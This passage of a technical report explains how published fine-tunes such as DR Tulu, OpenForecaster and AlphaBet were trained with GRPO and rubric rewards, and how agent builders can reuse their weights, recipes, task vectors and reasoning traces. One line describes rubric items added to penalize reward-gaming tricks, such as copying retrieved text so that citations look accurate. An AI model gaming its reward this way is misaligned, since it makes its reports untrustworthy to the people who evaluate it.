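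The training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated about 16,000 research sessions that GPT-5 had generated, including the searches. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5's own reasoning, so the group told GPT-5 to write out a substitute before each action. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, with real searches during training. A judge model gave each answer a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every rubric item, and a program combined the marks:

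score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Items with negative weights penalize faults. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 2 to answering the main question, 1 to covering a recent trial and −1 to copying sources word for word. An answer with full marks on the first item and half marks on the second scores 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83. If it also copies its sources, it scores 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5.

The rubrics change during training. Before training, a language model uses a web search to write some permanent items for each question. Then, each time DR Tulu produces a group of answers, the rubric writer compares them and proposes more items. Some reward useful findings that the rubric had missed, and others penalize tricks, such as copying retrieved text to make the citations look accurate. The program drops newer items on which every answer scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those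 that best separate the answers. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group.

Most of the improvement did not come from the changing rubrics. Using only the permanent items lowered the average score by at most 2 points, although the gap was widening as training continued. Basing the rubrics on search results also helped a little. In a shorter experiment, search-based rubrics raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without search. A single general grading prompt barely changed the average.

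The main results are averages over four benchmarks of long answers, covering scientific literature, health and general research:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5's sessions | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning (DR Tulu) | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open-weight model | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 65.8 |

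Imitating GPT-5 accounts for about two-thirds of DR Tulu's improvement over Qwen3-8B. Its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch comes largely from one benchmark that grades citations, which Tongyi does not provide. DR Tulu was 42 points ahead on that benchmark and 5 to 9 points ahead on the other three. The comparison with closed systems is less rigorous, because the researchers tested some of them on only 100 questions and took other scores from earlier publications. The closed systems also date from 2025. DR Tulu's price advantage is clearer. It cost about $0.002 per question on one benchmark, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research.

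Reinforcement learning used only questions with long answers, but the average score on three short-answer tests also rose, from 58.0 to 61.3. Most of the increase came from WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information by moving through websites, where the score rose from 31.9 to 39.0. This type of task was not new to the model, because the earlier imitation stage had included short-answer questions, some from a related WebWalker dataset. DR Tulu also beat Qwen3-8B with search on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, prepared with medical experts, although systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the correct facts. These gains carried over from one kind of search to another, so they are weak evidence of improvement in other work, such as writing software.

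The DR Tulu release contains almost everything an agent builder could want. Ai2's *DR Tulu*, the November 2025 announcement, lists the weights, the training recipe and code, the rubric generator, the evaluation programs and a software library that runs the tools. The library uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so users can substitute their own databases or search engines without retraining the model. rl-research's *DR Tulu 8B*, the download page, has the final weights from February 2026 and two earlier versions under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. According to the page, the model does not work well without the library. rl-research's *DR Tulu SFT 8B* provides the model from before reinforcement learning, which is already trained to use the tools.

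The training software may be more widely useful than the model. Training involves thousands of searches, and each one takes time, so the software lets some sessions continue while others wait for results. An agent builder could reuse this setup with different tools. Two earlier search models, Search-R1 and ASearcher, also came with weights, data and training code, but their developers trained them mainly on short factual questions. The final DR Tulu run took 27,000 GPU-hours, about 27 times as many as OpenForecaster's, so downloading DR Tulu's weights saves an agent builder much more computation than downloading OpenForecaster's.

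Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu on example sessions from GPT-5, and used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to judge answers. When they tested Qwen3-8B in the latter two roles, the average score was only 1.3 points lower after 1,000 steps. A developer could therefore do the reinforcement learning without a frontier API and with little loss in quality, but would still need another source of example sessions.

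### Decision support

A model can estimate a risk well and still give bad advice about it. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of dropping out, and an adviser must decide whether to offer extra support. The two possible mistakes are supporting a student who would have stayed anyway and failing to support one who then leaves. The better choice is the one with the lower expected cost:

| Cost of unnecessary support | Cost of a missed dropout | Expected cost of offering support | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
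|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | Offer support |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Wait |

The belief is 30% in both rows, but the costs reverse the decision. In general, acting is better when the probability is at least

cost of acting unnecessarily ÷ (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of failing to act)

This threshold is 9% in the first row and 91% in the second.

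In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, tested whether small models can learn this procedure. They turned 200 cases from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. They then kept the evidence the same but varied the costs and the framing, presenting the same problem as a choice about insurance, a bet or a contract. This let them separate two errors that a test of final answers would combine: changing the probability because the costs changed, and choosing an action that contradicts the stated probability.

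Untrained models often made both errors. When they were asked to answer without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions did not match their own stated probabilities. Introducing costs also shifted their probabilities by the equivalent of 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond what random variation would explain.

A program calculated the right action from the model's original probability, and the model learned to imitate answers containing both the probability and the action, without any reward. The researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training. For five of the six models, the error rate on those subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. Unfamiliar framings were harder, and when training had excluded a whole class of them, models answering without reasoning still misapplied the costs 16% to 43% of the time.

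The benefit was smaller for models that could already reason through the problem. Before training, three of the larger models made errors in only 5% to 8% of decisions when told to work step by step. Training them on worked calculations reduced this to below 2% on familiar framings, but two of the three did worse than before on classes of framings excluded from training. An agent builder with a stronger model might gain little from this fine-tune, although the largest model in the study had only 12 billion parameters.

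Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some problems with irrelevant details. Untrained models answering without reasoning identified what was missing in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the others. But decisions got worse when one model both checked for missing information and made the decision, so the researchers split the work between two fine-tunes. One checked whether the problem was complete and passed complete problems to the other, which chose an action. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six base models, handling 88% to 99% of problems correctly.

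Coherent decisions can still rest on wrong beliefs. The researchers deliberately preserved each model's own probabilities instead of correcting them against real outcomes, so a model that badly underestimates dropout risk would keep doing so. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a similar limit for a model trained to make choices under uncertainty. Its choices were about as good as its beliefs allowed, and its remaining errors came from those beliefs. A fine-tune of this kind would be most useful to someone who already has a good forecaster.

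Yamin and colleagues promise to release their code, cases and model outputs with the paper. They do not list the trained adapters, which are small files of extra weights, as part of that release. Withholding the adapters would protect little, because the datasets are public, the prompts are in the paper, and each adapter can be trained on one GPU.

### How close each fine-tune is to an agent

| Fine-tune | Tools the model uses | Steps | Reward |
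|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (OpenForecaster) | None; a separate program supplies news | One response | Correctness plus an adapted Brier score |
| Research plans | None | One response | Share of rubric items satisfied, with a format penalty |
| Research with search (DR Tulu) | Web search, page reading and paper search | Up to 10 tool calls, then a report | Weighted rubric score, plus small rewards for format, searching and citations |
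| Decision support | None | One response, or two with a separate completeness check | None; the model imitates calculated answers |

Only DR Tulu learned from the results of its own actions in training. If a search returned nothing useful, the model had to try something else, and the final reward depended partly on how well it did so. The decision-support models learned to recognize that a cost was missing, but not to find it. Yamin and colleagues leave that step to future work.

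The type of reward does not determine how close a model is to an agent. Both research projects used rubrics, and Goel and colleagues suggest, as a next step, using them to train systems that search and run code. A developer could also train a forecaster to find its own news instead of relying on a separate program. That might improve the forecasts, and publishing the model would give agent builders one that has practiced choosing searches and acting on the results.

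A model that gives only one response can still be part of an agent. A builder could have a planning model write the experiments, another model run them and a decision-support model judge whether to continue. The builder would have to supply the tools and the program connecting the models, and none of the models would have been trained to work with the others. With DR Tulu, much of that work is already done, at least for research that consists of searching and reading.

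## What agent builders can do with the published weights

An agent builder who downloads the weights of OpenForecaster or DR Tulu can use them in four ways.

| Use | What the builder supplies | Result | Works with any other model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the fine-tune as a component | A connecting program and suitable inputs | Forecasts, plans or reports for the agent to act on | Yes |
| Train it further on agent tasks | Tasks, tools, a reward and GPUs | A new agent built on the fine-tune | No other model involved |
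| Add its task vector to another model, or merge the two | A compatible model and some test questions | One model that may have both sets of skills | No |
| Generate reasoning traces from it | Questions, preferably with known answers | Training text for a different model | Yes |

### Calling the fine-tune as a component

A purchasing agent might have to choose between ordering parts now and waiting. Its main model writes a question about whether a tariff will take effect before the delivery date, a program finds recent news on the subject, and OpenForecaster returns a probability of 30%. The main model then uses this estimate to choose an action. Neither model's weights change, so the main model can come from any developer, and it can be a closed model available only through an API.

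An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single GPU, so the hardware is cheap. The builder also has to supply the news passages for OpenForecaster or the software library for DR Tulu.

The agent benefits only at steps where the component's answer matters. A better forecast won't help an agent that fails because it misreads a web page. The main model also has to act sensibly on the probability it receives. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, small untrained models running without reasoning often failed to act sensibly even on their own probabilities.

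### Training it further on agent tasks

A builder can also train the fine-tune further to make a new agent. The builder gives the model tools and tasks and scores its attempts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the published weights. This usually takes more work than the other three uses, because the builder needs an environment for the agent to act in, a way to check success and a lot of computing power.

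A fine-tune that makes rare successes more common can speed up that training, even if it is still too unreliable to use. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model completes a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including at least one success. If it completes the task 10% of the time, the chance is 57%.

DR Tulu probably offers this head start on research tasks, because it can already search and respond to what it finds. A builder who wants to train with a different reward can start from the version of DR Tulu from before reinforcement learning. The case for OpenForecaster is weaker, since it was trained only on single responses. Builders could test it directly by training OpenForecaster and the original Qwen3-8B on the same agent tasks with the same amount of compute and comparing the results.

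### Adding a task vector to another model

A task vector is the difference between the weights of two related models. A builder can compute it by subtraction and add it to a third model, with no further training. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, used this method to copy the effect of reinforcement learning from one model to another. They started with two public versions of Qwen2.5, an older model family from Alibaba. Both versions had learned from the same mathematics problems, one through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating worked solutions, and the other through GRPO. The calculation has two steps:

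*v* = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

θ_new = θ_target + α × *v*

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, *v* is the task vector, and α sets how much of it to add. A model with only three weights shows how this works:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO model | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| SFT model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Task vector *v* | +0.03 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Target model | 0.48 | −0.25 | 0.12 |
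| New model, α = 1 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| New model, α = 0.5 | 0.495 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

Reinforcement learning did not change the second weight, so the target model keeps its own value for it. Zbeeb and colleagues subtract the SFT model rather than the original Qwen2.5 to cancel out what the SFT and reinforcement learning models both learned from the mathematics problems. They hope the remainder is a general improvement in reasoning.

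The models must match in three respects:

- Architecture. The subtraction pairs up weights by position, so the models need the same layers with the same dimensions. A vector from an 8-billion-parameter model does not fit a 32-billion-parameter model, even in the same family.
- Tokenizer. A tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, and the model stores a row of weights for each number. If number 500 means "tax" in one model and "river" in another, adding the vector changes the weights for the wrong word.
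- Starting checkpoint. Two models that began from different random weights can do the same job with differently arranged parts. A change that helps in one model may then land on an unrelated part of the other.

The starting-checkpoint requirement is based on linear mode connectivity. When two models come from the same checkpoint, a builder can often blend their weights in any proportion and get a model that is not much worse than the poorer of the two. This makes it plausible that adding the vector to the target won't make the target much worse either, but that isn't guaranteed, because the result is not a blend of the two models that produced the vector.

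OpenForecaster and DR Tulu meet all three conditions, since both started from Qwen3-8B. A builder could subtract Qwen3-8B's weights from OpenForecaster's and add the difference to DR Tulu's, hoping to get a forecaster that finds its own news. A builder could also use the DR Tulu versions from before and after reinforcement learning to do the subtraction Zbeeb and colleagues used. The arithmetic takes seconds with free software, so a builder can try many combinations and keep whichever tests best.

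### Whether the vector carries reasoning

Zbeeb and colleagues added their vectors to the standard instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested the results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short Python programs), five tasks from BigBenchHard (mostly logic and arithmetic puzzles) and two other benchmarks. They also tested each new model with the instruction "Think step by step". The scores are percentages:

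| Model and benchmark | Original | With vector | With vector and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| 1.5B, HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| 1.5B, BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| 7B, BigBenchHard | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, compare the last column with the original model, which was not told to think step by step. That instruction might have helped the original model too. The middle column shows the effect of the vector alone, which is a GSM8K gain of 2.6 points for the smaller model. All the results come from single runs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is about four more correct programs, and the models generated their programs with some randomness.

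The low starting scores are a bigger problem. Alibaba's published GSM8K scores for these two models are about 73% and 92%, compared with 45% and 55% here. Prompts and grading methods vary, but a 37-point gap for the larger model suggests it could solve many of the problems it failed in this test. It may have given answers in a form the grader did not recognize, or the prompt may not have suited it. Adding the vector raised its score to 60% at best, still far below the 92% Alibaba reports.

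The 1.5B model's scores on other benchmarks are consistent with this. Three of the five BigBenchHard tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing on those and failing the other two would earn about 11% overall. The original model scored 6.7%, and the rise from there to 16.9% was the largest improvement in the study. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, the original model scored 25.6%, which is about chance. When a model does no better than chance, making its answers readable can look like a large gain in reasoning.

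GRPO could well have taught this tidy formatting, since a correct answer is rewarded only if the checking program can find it. Subtracting the SFT model removes some of what the models learned about format, but perhaps not all. Zbeeb and colleagues noticed that outputs were more structured and consistently formatted after they added the vector.

*Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) describes an example from a related method. A small model asked to work out the cost of six erasers and eight pencils repeated one meaningless word 502 times until it ran out of space. After the researchers injected a vector, it wrote a short, correct solution. The vector helped, but this doesn't show that the model had lacked the ability to multiply and add.

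Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the 1.5B model, which lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability. The drop does show that the vector affects performance, but subtracting a vector that helps with format would also lower the score, and so might any arbitrary change of the same size. Adding a random vector of equal length would have tested whether the size of the change explains the drop. To test whether format explains it, someone could find a prompt that brings the original model close to Alibaba's score and see whether the vector still helps.

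The gains persisted on GSM8K problems altered with typos, irrelevant numbers or shuffled sentences, where the vector alone added 2.6 to 3.7 points. This makes memorized wording an unlikely explanation, but the expected answer format could still explain the gains if it stayed the same.

A separate test on a larger model gave bigger gains. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used s1-32B, a model trained to reason by imitating 1,000 selected examples. They subtracted the weights of the Qwen model it came from and added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model from the same family. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, EZO's score rose from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English, slightly above s1-32B's scores of 9 and 14.

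Performance improved steadily as the researchers added more of the vector, which is encouraging. However, they ran the test once and counted a response as correct if it contained the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a long chain of reasoning can include the right one by accident, and the vector probably made responses longer. The test also doesn't strictly replicate *Reasoning Vectors*, because s1-32B was trained on examples rather than with reinforcement learning. Oguchi and colleagues chose these models because they were the only compatible set they had, so finding compatible models can be difficult in practice even with thousands online.

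### Merging agents

Builders can also combine several fine-tunes at once. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. One specialized in coding, one in using tools and one in remembering long documents. The averages cover four tests in each of the three areas:

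| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.7 |
| Coding agent | 49.4 |
| Tool-use agent | 54.2 |
| Memory agent | 57.8 |
| All three, plain task arithmetic | 58.3 |
| All three, best earlier merging method | 63.3 |
| All three, the new method | 66.6 |

The merged models have an advantage on this average because two-thirds of the tests are outside each specialist's area, so a comparison within one area is stricter. On one test of making several tool calls at once, the tool-use agent scored 89.0, the model merged with plain task arithmetic scored 69.5, and the model merged with the new method scored 91.0.

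Plain merging did poorly because it averages the changes. Suppose training raised a weight by 0.06 in the tool-use agent and didn't change it in the other two. The average change is 0.02, so merging removes two-thirds of the tool-use agent's change. This happens often after reinforcement learning, which tends to change only some of the weights. The coding agent differed from the original model in 3.2% of its weights, the tool-use agent in 46.2% and the memory agent in 54.3%. Yuan and colleagues therefore average only the weights that changed in two or more agents. They keep the other changes in full or enlarge them by up to 20%.

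The merged model reportedly surpasses the specialists on most tests, though some of the gains are very small in absolute terms. On one tool-use test, the score rose from 58.3 to 70.8, but the test has only 24 questions, so the merged model answered just three more correctly.

Merging is attractive to agent builders because reinforcement learning on several tasks at once requires running all the environments and rewards side by side. Yuan and colleagues give the example of UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates graphical interfaces, whose developers trained specialists separately and then merged them. A published fine-tune of the same base model could be added to such a merge. But the three models in this experiment had already trained on coding, tool use or long documents, so the results are limited evidence about adding a forecaster.

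Merging can also break the format that an agent's software depends on. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) looks at adding instruction-following to a reasoning model. The merged model can fail to mark where its reasoning ends and its answer begins, even though the two task vectors barely overlap, which suggests that they should not interfere. The agent's software might then miss a tool call or mistake part of the reasoning for one.

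Yuan and colleagues tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and describe models above 70 billion as an open question. They also expect more conflicts as more agents are merged.

### Generating reasoning traces

A builder can use a fine-tune's reasoning traces, the text it writes on the way to an answer, to teach another model the same skill. The builder gives the fine-tune a set of questions, collects its reasoning and answers, discards the poor ones and trains the other model to imitate the rest. Only text passes between the models, so they can have different architectures and tokenizers.

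A fairly small number of traces can be enough to improve a model's reasoning. In the test by Oguchi and colleagues, s1-32B solved twice as many of the English AIME problems as the model it was fine-tuned from, after training to imitate 1,000 examples. Its developers had removed low-quality examples by hand and dropped questions that Qwen2.5 models could already answer. Builders also don't need the teacher's weights, since the OpenForecaster and DR Tulu teams both collected examples from closed models.

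Published weights make it easier to collect reasoning traces. A builder can generate as many traces as their hardware allows and sample many attempts at each question, and nobody can cut off access. A private service also exposes some trace text, but its operator can limit it.

Selecting good traces is harder in forecasting than in mathematics because a forecast can score well by luck. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and the fine-tune sometimes assigns them a probability of 70% and sometimes 90%. If the builder keeps only forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05, the only ones left are the 90% forecasts for events that happened. A model trained on these traces would learn to assign 90% to events that happen 70% of the time. The builder can avoid this by keeping all the forecasts, or by selecting on their average score over many similar questions.

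The quality of the teacher model also limits the benefit. A model of similar size with no forecasting training may learn something from an 8-billion-parameter forecaster. A much stronger model might learn better calibration, but could also pick up the forecaster's weaker knowledge and reasoning.

### How often people reuse published models

Reuse is common on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models, with around 3 million recorded links from parent models to models derived from them. The links cover fine-tunes, merges, adapters and quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

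Merging accounts for little of this activity. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that merges are much rarer than other derivatives. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that merged models made up 3.8% of downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025 up to August. Task vectors take little compute to try, but few people seem to download the resulting models. From 2024 to 2025, the download share of models using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, such as an adapter's, rose from 6.5% to 8.8%, and that of quantized models rose from 3.8% to 12.2%.

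Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes are much more likely than adapters or quantized copies to have other models derived from them. In their example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies as direct derivatives, and only two of the fine-tunes led to further models. Most published fine-tunes may therefore attract little reuse, while a few become the basis for many others.

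Models derived from published weights do not always keep the original license. Among about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15% had different licenses, and the changes tended to go from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original terms. If a developer publishes weights under a license that forbids use in agents, some later versions may drop that restriction.

These figures cover all kinds of models, including image generators, and don't count reasoning fine-tunes separately. They also miss private reuse. A company that downloads a forecaster, trains it further and keeps the result private adds to the download count but creates no public link. If a company merges its own specialist models before publishing an agent, as the UI-TARS-2 developers did, the merge may not appear in the records either.

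### Which builders can use which route

Builders who use the same base model as the fine-tune can use all four routes. For OpenForecaster and DR Tulu, that model is Qwen3-8B. A team using a larger Qwen3 model or a newer generation of Qwen can call the fine-tune, train it further as a separate agent or learn from its traces, but cannot add its task vector. The vector therefore loses its use as builders replace their base models.

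A frontier lab with its own architecture could in principle train an 8-billion-parameter fine-tune into a small agent. But it can use the fine-tune to improve its main models only as a component or a source of traces, and it has little need for either because its own models are much stronger.

Alibaba is a partial exception because it develops Qwen. A fine-tune of Qwen3-8B fits Alibaba's own model exactly, and Alibaba could merge the published weights or train them further as easily as any outside builder. A developer who chooses an open base to avoid helping one leading laboratory may therefore give the most compatible version of the work to the leading laboratory that made the base.

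## What agent builders can do with the published recipe and reward

A training recipe is the published description or code of the data pipeline, algorithm, settings and order of stages a developer used to train a model. Builders who replace Qwen3-8B with a newer model can no longer use OpenForecaster's task vector, but they can run its recipe on the new model. A good recipe also covers failed attempts. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, reports that training on scientific preprints brought no notable improvement on any of its math benchmarks, although developers commonly included such preprints in math training data.

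Unlike downloaded weights, which work immediately, a recipe requires GPUs, data and time. It is most useful to builders who have all three and a better base model than the one in the release.

### How GRPO spread

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a specialized mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The training set had about 144,000 questions, and the model generated 64 answers to each question it trained on. Its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) reports that GRPO needs about 60% as much memory as PPO.

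Almost nothing in GRPO is specific to mathematics. It needs a model that can attempt a task several times and a program that can score each attempt. For an agent, one attempt is the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results that leads to a final answer. The main change is that the training loss leaves out the text returned by the tools, because the model didn't write it.

DeepSeek then used GRPO for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Levy describes the DeepSeekMath and R1 papers as the first large documented successes of reinforcement learning for language models of this type, and GRPO as one of the innovations behind them. Less than two years after GRPO appeared in DeepSeekMath, a mathematics release, builders were using it to train agents. Open-source developers adapted it to models that call tools, and Levy used their work to train forecasters that could look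 up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The DR Tulu team used it to train a model that searches the web.

GRPO has remained useful for longer than DeepSeekMath, the model it was introduced with. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used a version of GRPO on another company's model, which had 15 times as many parameters as DeepSeekMath. By then, few people had any reason to build on DeepSeekMath's own weights.

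Nobody can know how agent training would have developed if DeepSeek had kept GRPO private. DeepSeek would still have had it for R1, so publication mattered only to other developers, who had alternatives. PPO was already widely used, and ReMax, a rival algorithm, appeared in 2023. OpenAI released o1 before R1 came out. Levy sees signs that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made similar advances, but the companies have not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether they use GRPO. Publication probably helped groups with limited hardware the most, since they had the most to gain from GRPO's lower memory use.

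DeepSeekMath was also unusually successful. Of the many mathematics fine-tunes from that period, including WizardMath and MetaMath, no other produced an algorithm that spread as widely. A developer deciding whether to publish a fine-tune can't assume that its recipe will be as influential.

### The first forecasting recipe

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) from Lightning Rod Labs, Stanford and the London School of Economics applied DeepSeek's GRPO to forecasting. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. The reward was its negative Brier score. Training took about three days on eight H100 GPUs. The starting model also came from DeepSeek, which had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B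 on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. It gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. When the researchers stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers now contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They added penalties for both faults and for failing to explain the forecast. With these penalties and 100,000 more training questions, gibberish was less common and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

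The researchers tested the models on 1,265 later questions from Polymarket:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

ReMax did about as well as the modified GRPO, which suggests that this project, at least, didn't need GRPO. Both were still well behind the market.

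Lightning Rod Labs kept the program that wrote the 100,000 extra questions private. But by December 2025, seven months after the first version of the paper appeared, Chandak and colleagues had released OpenForecaster with their own open question generator.

OpenForecaster's developers learned from this work but did not follow its warning about repeated training passes. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes had caused severe overfitting. OpenForecaster's developers made five passes through their data, and their model still improved on new questions. A training problem reported for one model and dataset may therefore not occur with others.

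Other researchers used GRPO for forecasting in different ways. In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026), each response lists several plausible future events instead of one. Levy rewarded models for matching Polymarket's prices, arguing that single outcomes are too noisy. If an event has a one-in-six chance, the best forecast is about 17%, but the recorded outcome is always 0 or 1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 512 questions came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but Levy had trained it to match those prices and Sonnet had no such training. OpenForecaster's results show that outcomes can work as a reward with enough questions.

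### Forecast-Dojo, a reusable training environment

Training an agent to do its own research requires an environment, which is the software that gives the agent tasks, runs its tools and scores its results. Levy's Wikipedia tool made training slow and expensive, and Wikipedia's servers could fail or limit requests. Live web search has the leakage problem that OpenForecaster's developers avoided by using archived news.

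Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an environment that replays past events from a fixed archive. It contains 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles. Each forecast follows the same steps:

1. The environment gives the agent a question, the possible outcomes and a date before the event was settled.
2. The agent searches the archive and reads articles. The software hides everything dated after the forecast date.
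3. The agent can run short Python programs, for example to extend a trend or calculate how often similar events happened.
4. The agent gives a probability for each outcome, and the environment scores it against the recorded result, which the agent never sees.
5. The environment moves to a later date, more articles become available, and the agent forecasts the same event again.

Each event gets roughly as many forecast dates as the square root of its available days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten, so that long events don't dominate the training data. An event with 36 available days gets six forecasts.

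Many of the questions have more than two possible outcomes, so the environment uses a broader version of the Brier score. It adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes:

Brier score = sum over outcomes of (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10% and the first wins, the score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. On a yes-or-no question, this version gives twice the usual Brier score, so the numbers below are not comparable with those from Turtel and colleagues.

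The environment seems to test research. Ye and colleagues ran 12 models on 230 events, and all 12 forecast better with the tools. With tools, the average score improved from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 near the end, as more news became available, but without tools it barely changed.

The environment can also produce training data. Qwen3-235B worked through the training events, and the smaller Qwen3-30B was then trained to imitate its searches and reasoning. On later events, the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and it made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, so training took the model from much worse than an uninformed forecast to slightly better than one.

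The code and data are public. Because the events have already been decided, a builder can run the same one thousands of times without waiting for an outcome. To add events, a builder needs settled questions and dated news about them.

### AlphaBet, a forecaster that does its own research

AlphaBet, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, uses the Forecast-Dojo environment for reinforcement learning. Its base is GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ye and colleagues trained it on 1,028 of the environment's events, averaging nearly four forecast dates each.

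For each question and date, the model makes 16 separate attempts. In each, it can search, read and compute for up to 80 rounds before giving its probabilities. The reward is the negative Brier score, minus penalties for badly formatted answers and for calling tools that don't exist. If an attempt has a Brier score of 0.40 and one in ten of its tool calls names a tool that doesn't exist, the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is −0.45. GRPO then subtracts the mean of the 16 rewards from each one, without dividing by the standard deviation.

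Much of the recipe and reward comes from earlier releases. Ye and colleagues credit Turtel's and Chandak's groups with leaving out the division in forecasting. The questions, tools and date limits come from Forecast-Dojo, and the team rebuilt the news archive using its published method. They ran the reinforcement learning with Slime, an open-source program. AlphaBet adds training on the searches themselves and on several dates for each event, along with a mathematical analysis of the division.

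The tests used events from March to May 2026, after the training period. The FutureX questions are not the ones in OpenForecaster's own test.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | FutureX Brier score | FutureX accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
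| With BLF, a forecasting program | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 | 51.1% |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's recipe | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

AlphaBet's improvement on Forecast-Dojo is well outside the margin of error. BLF, which makes the unchanged model keep a running record of its beliefs, got more than half of that improvement without any training. However, BLF had an advantage because the team averaged four of its forecasts before scoring them and did not do this for the other models. On the same events, the best model in the Forecast-Dojo study, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.554 and the market scored 0.498. That study treated unusable answers more leniently.

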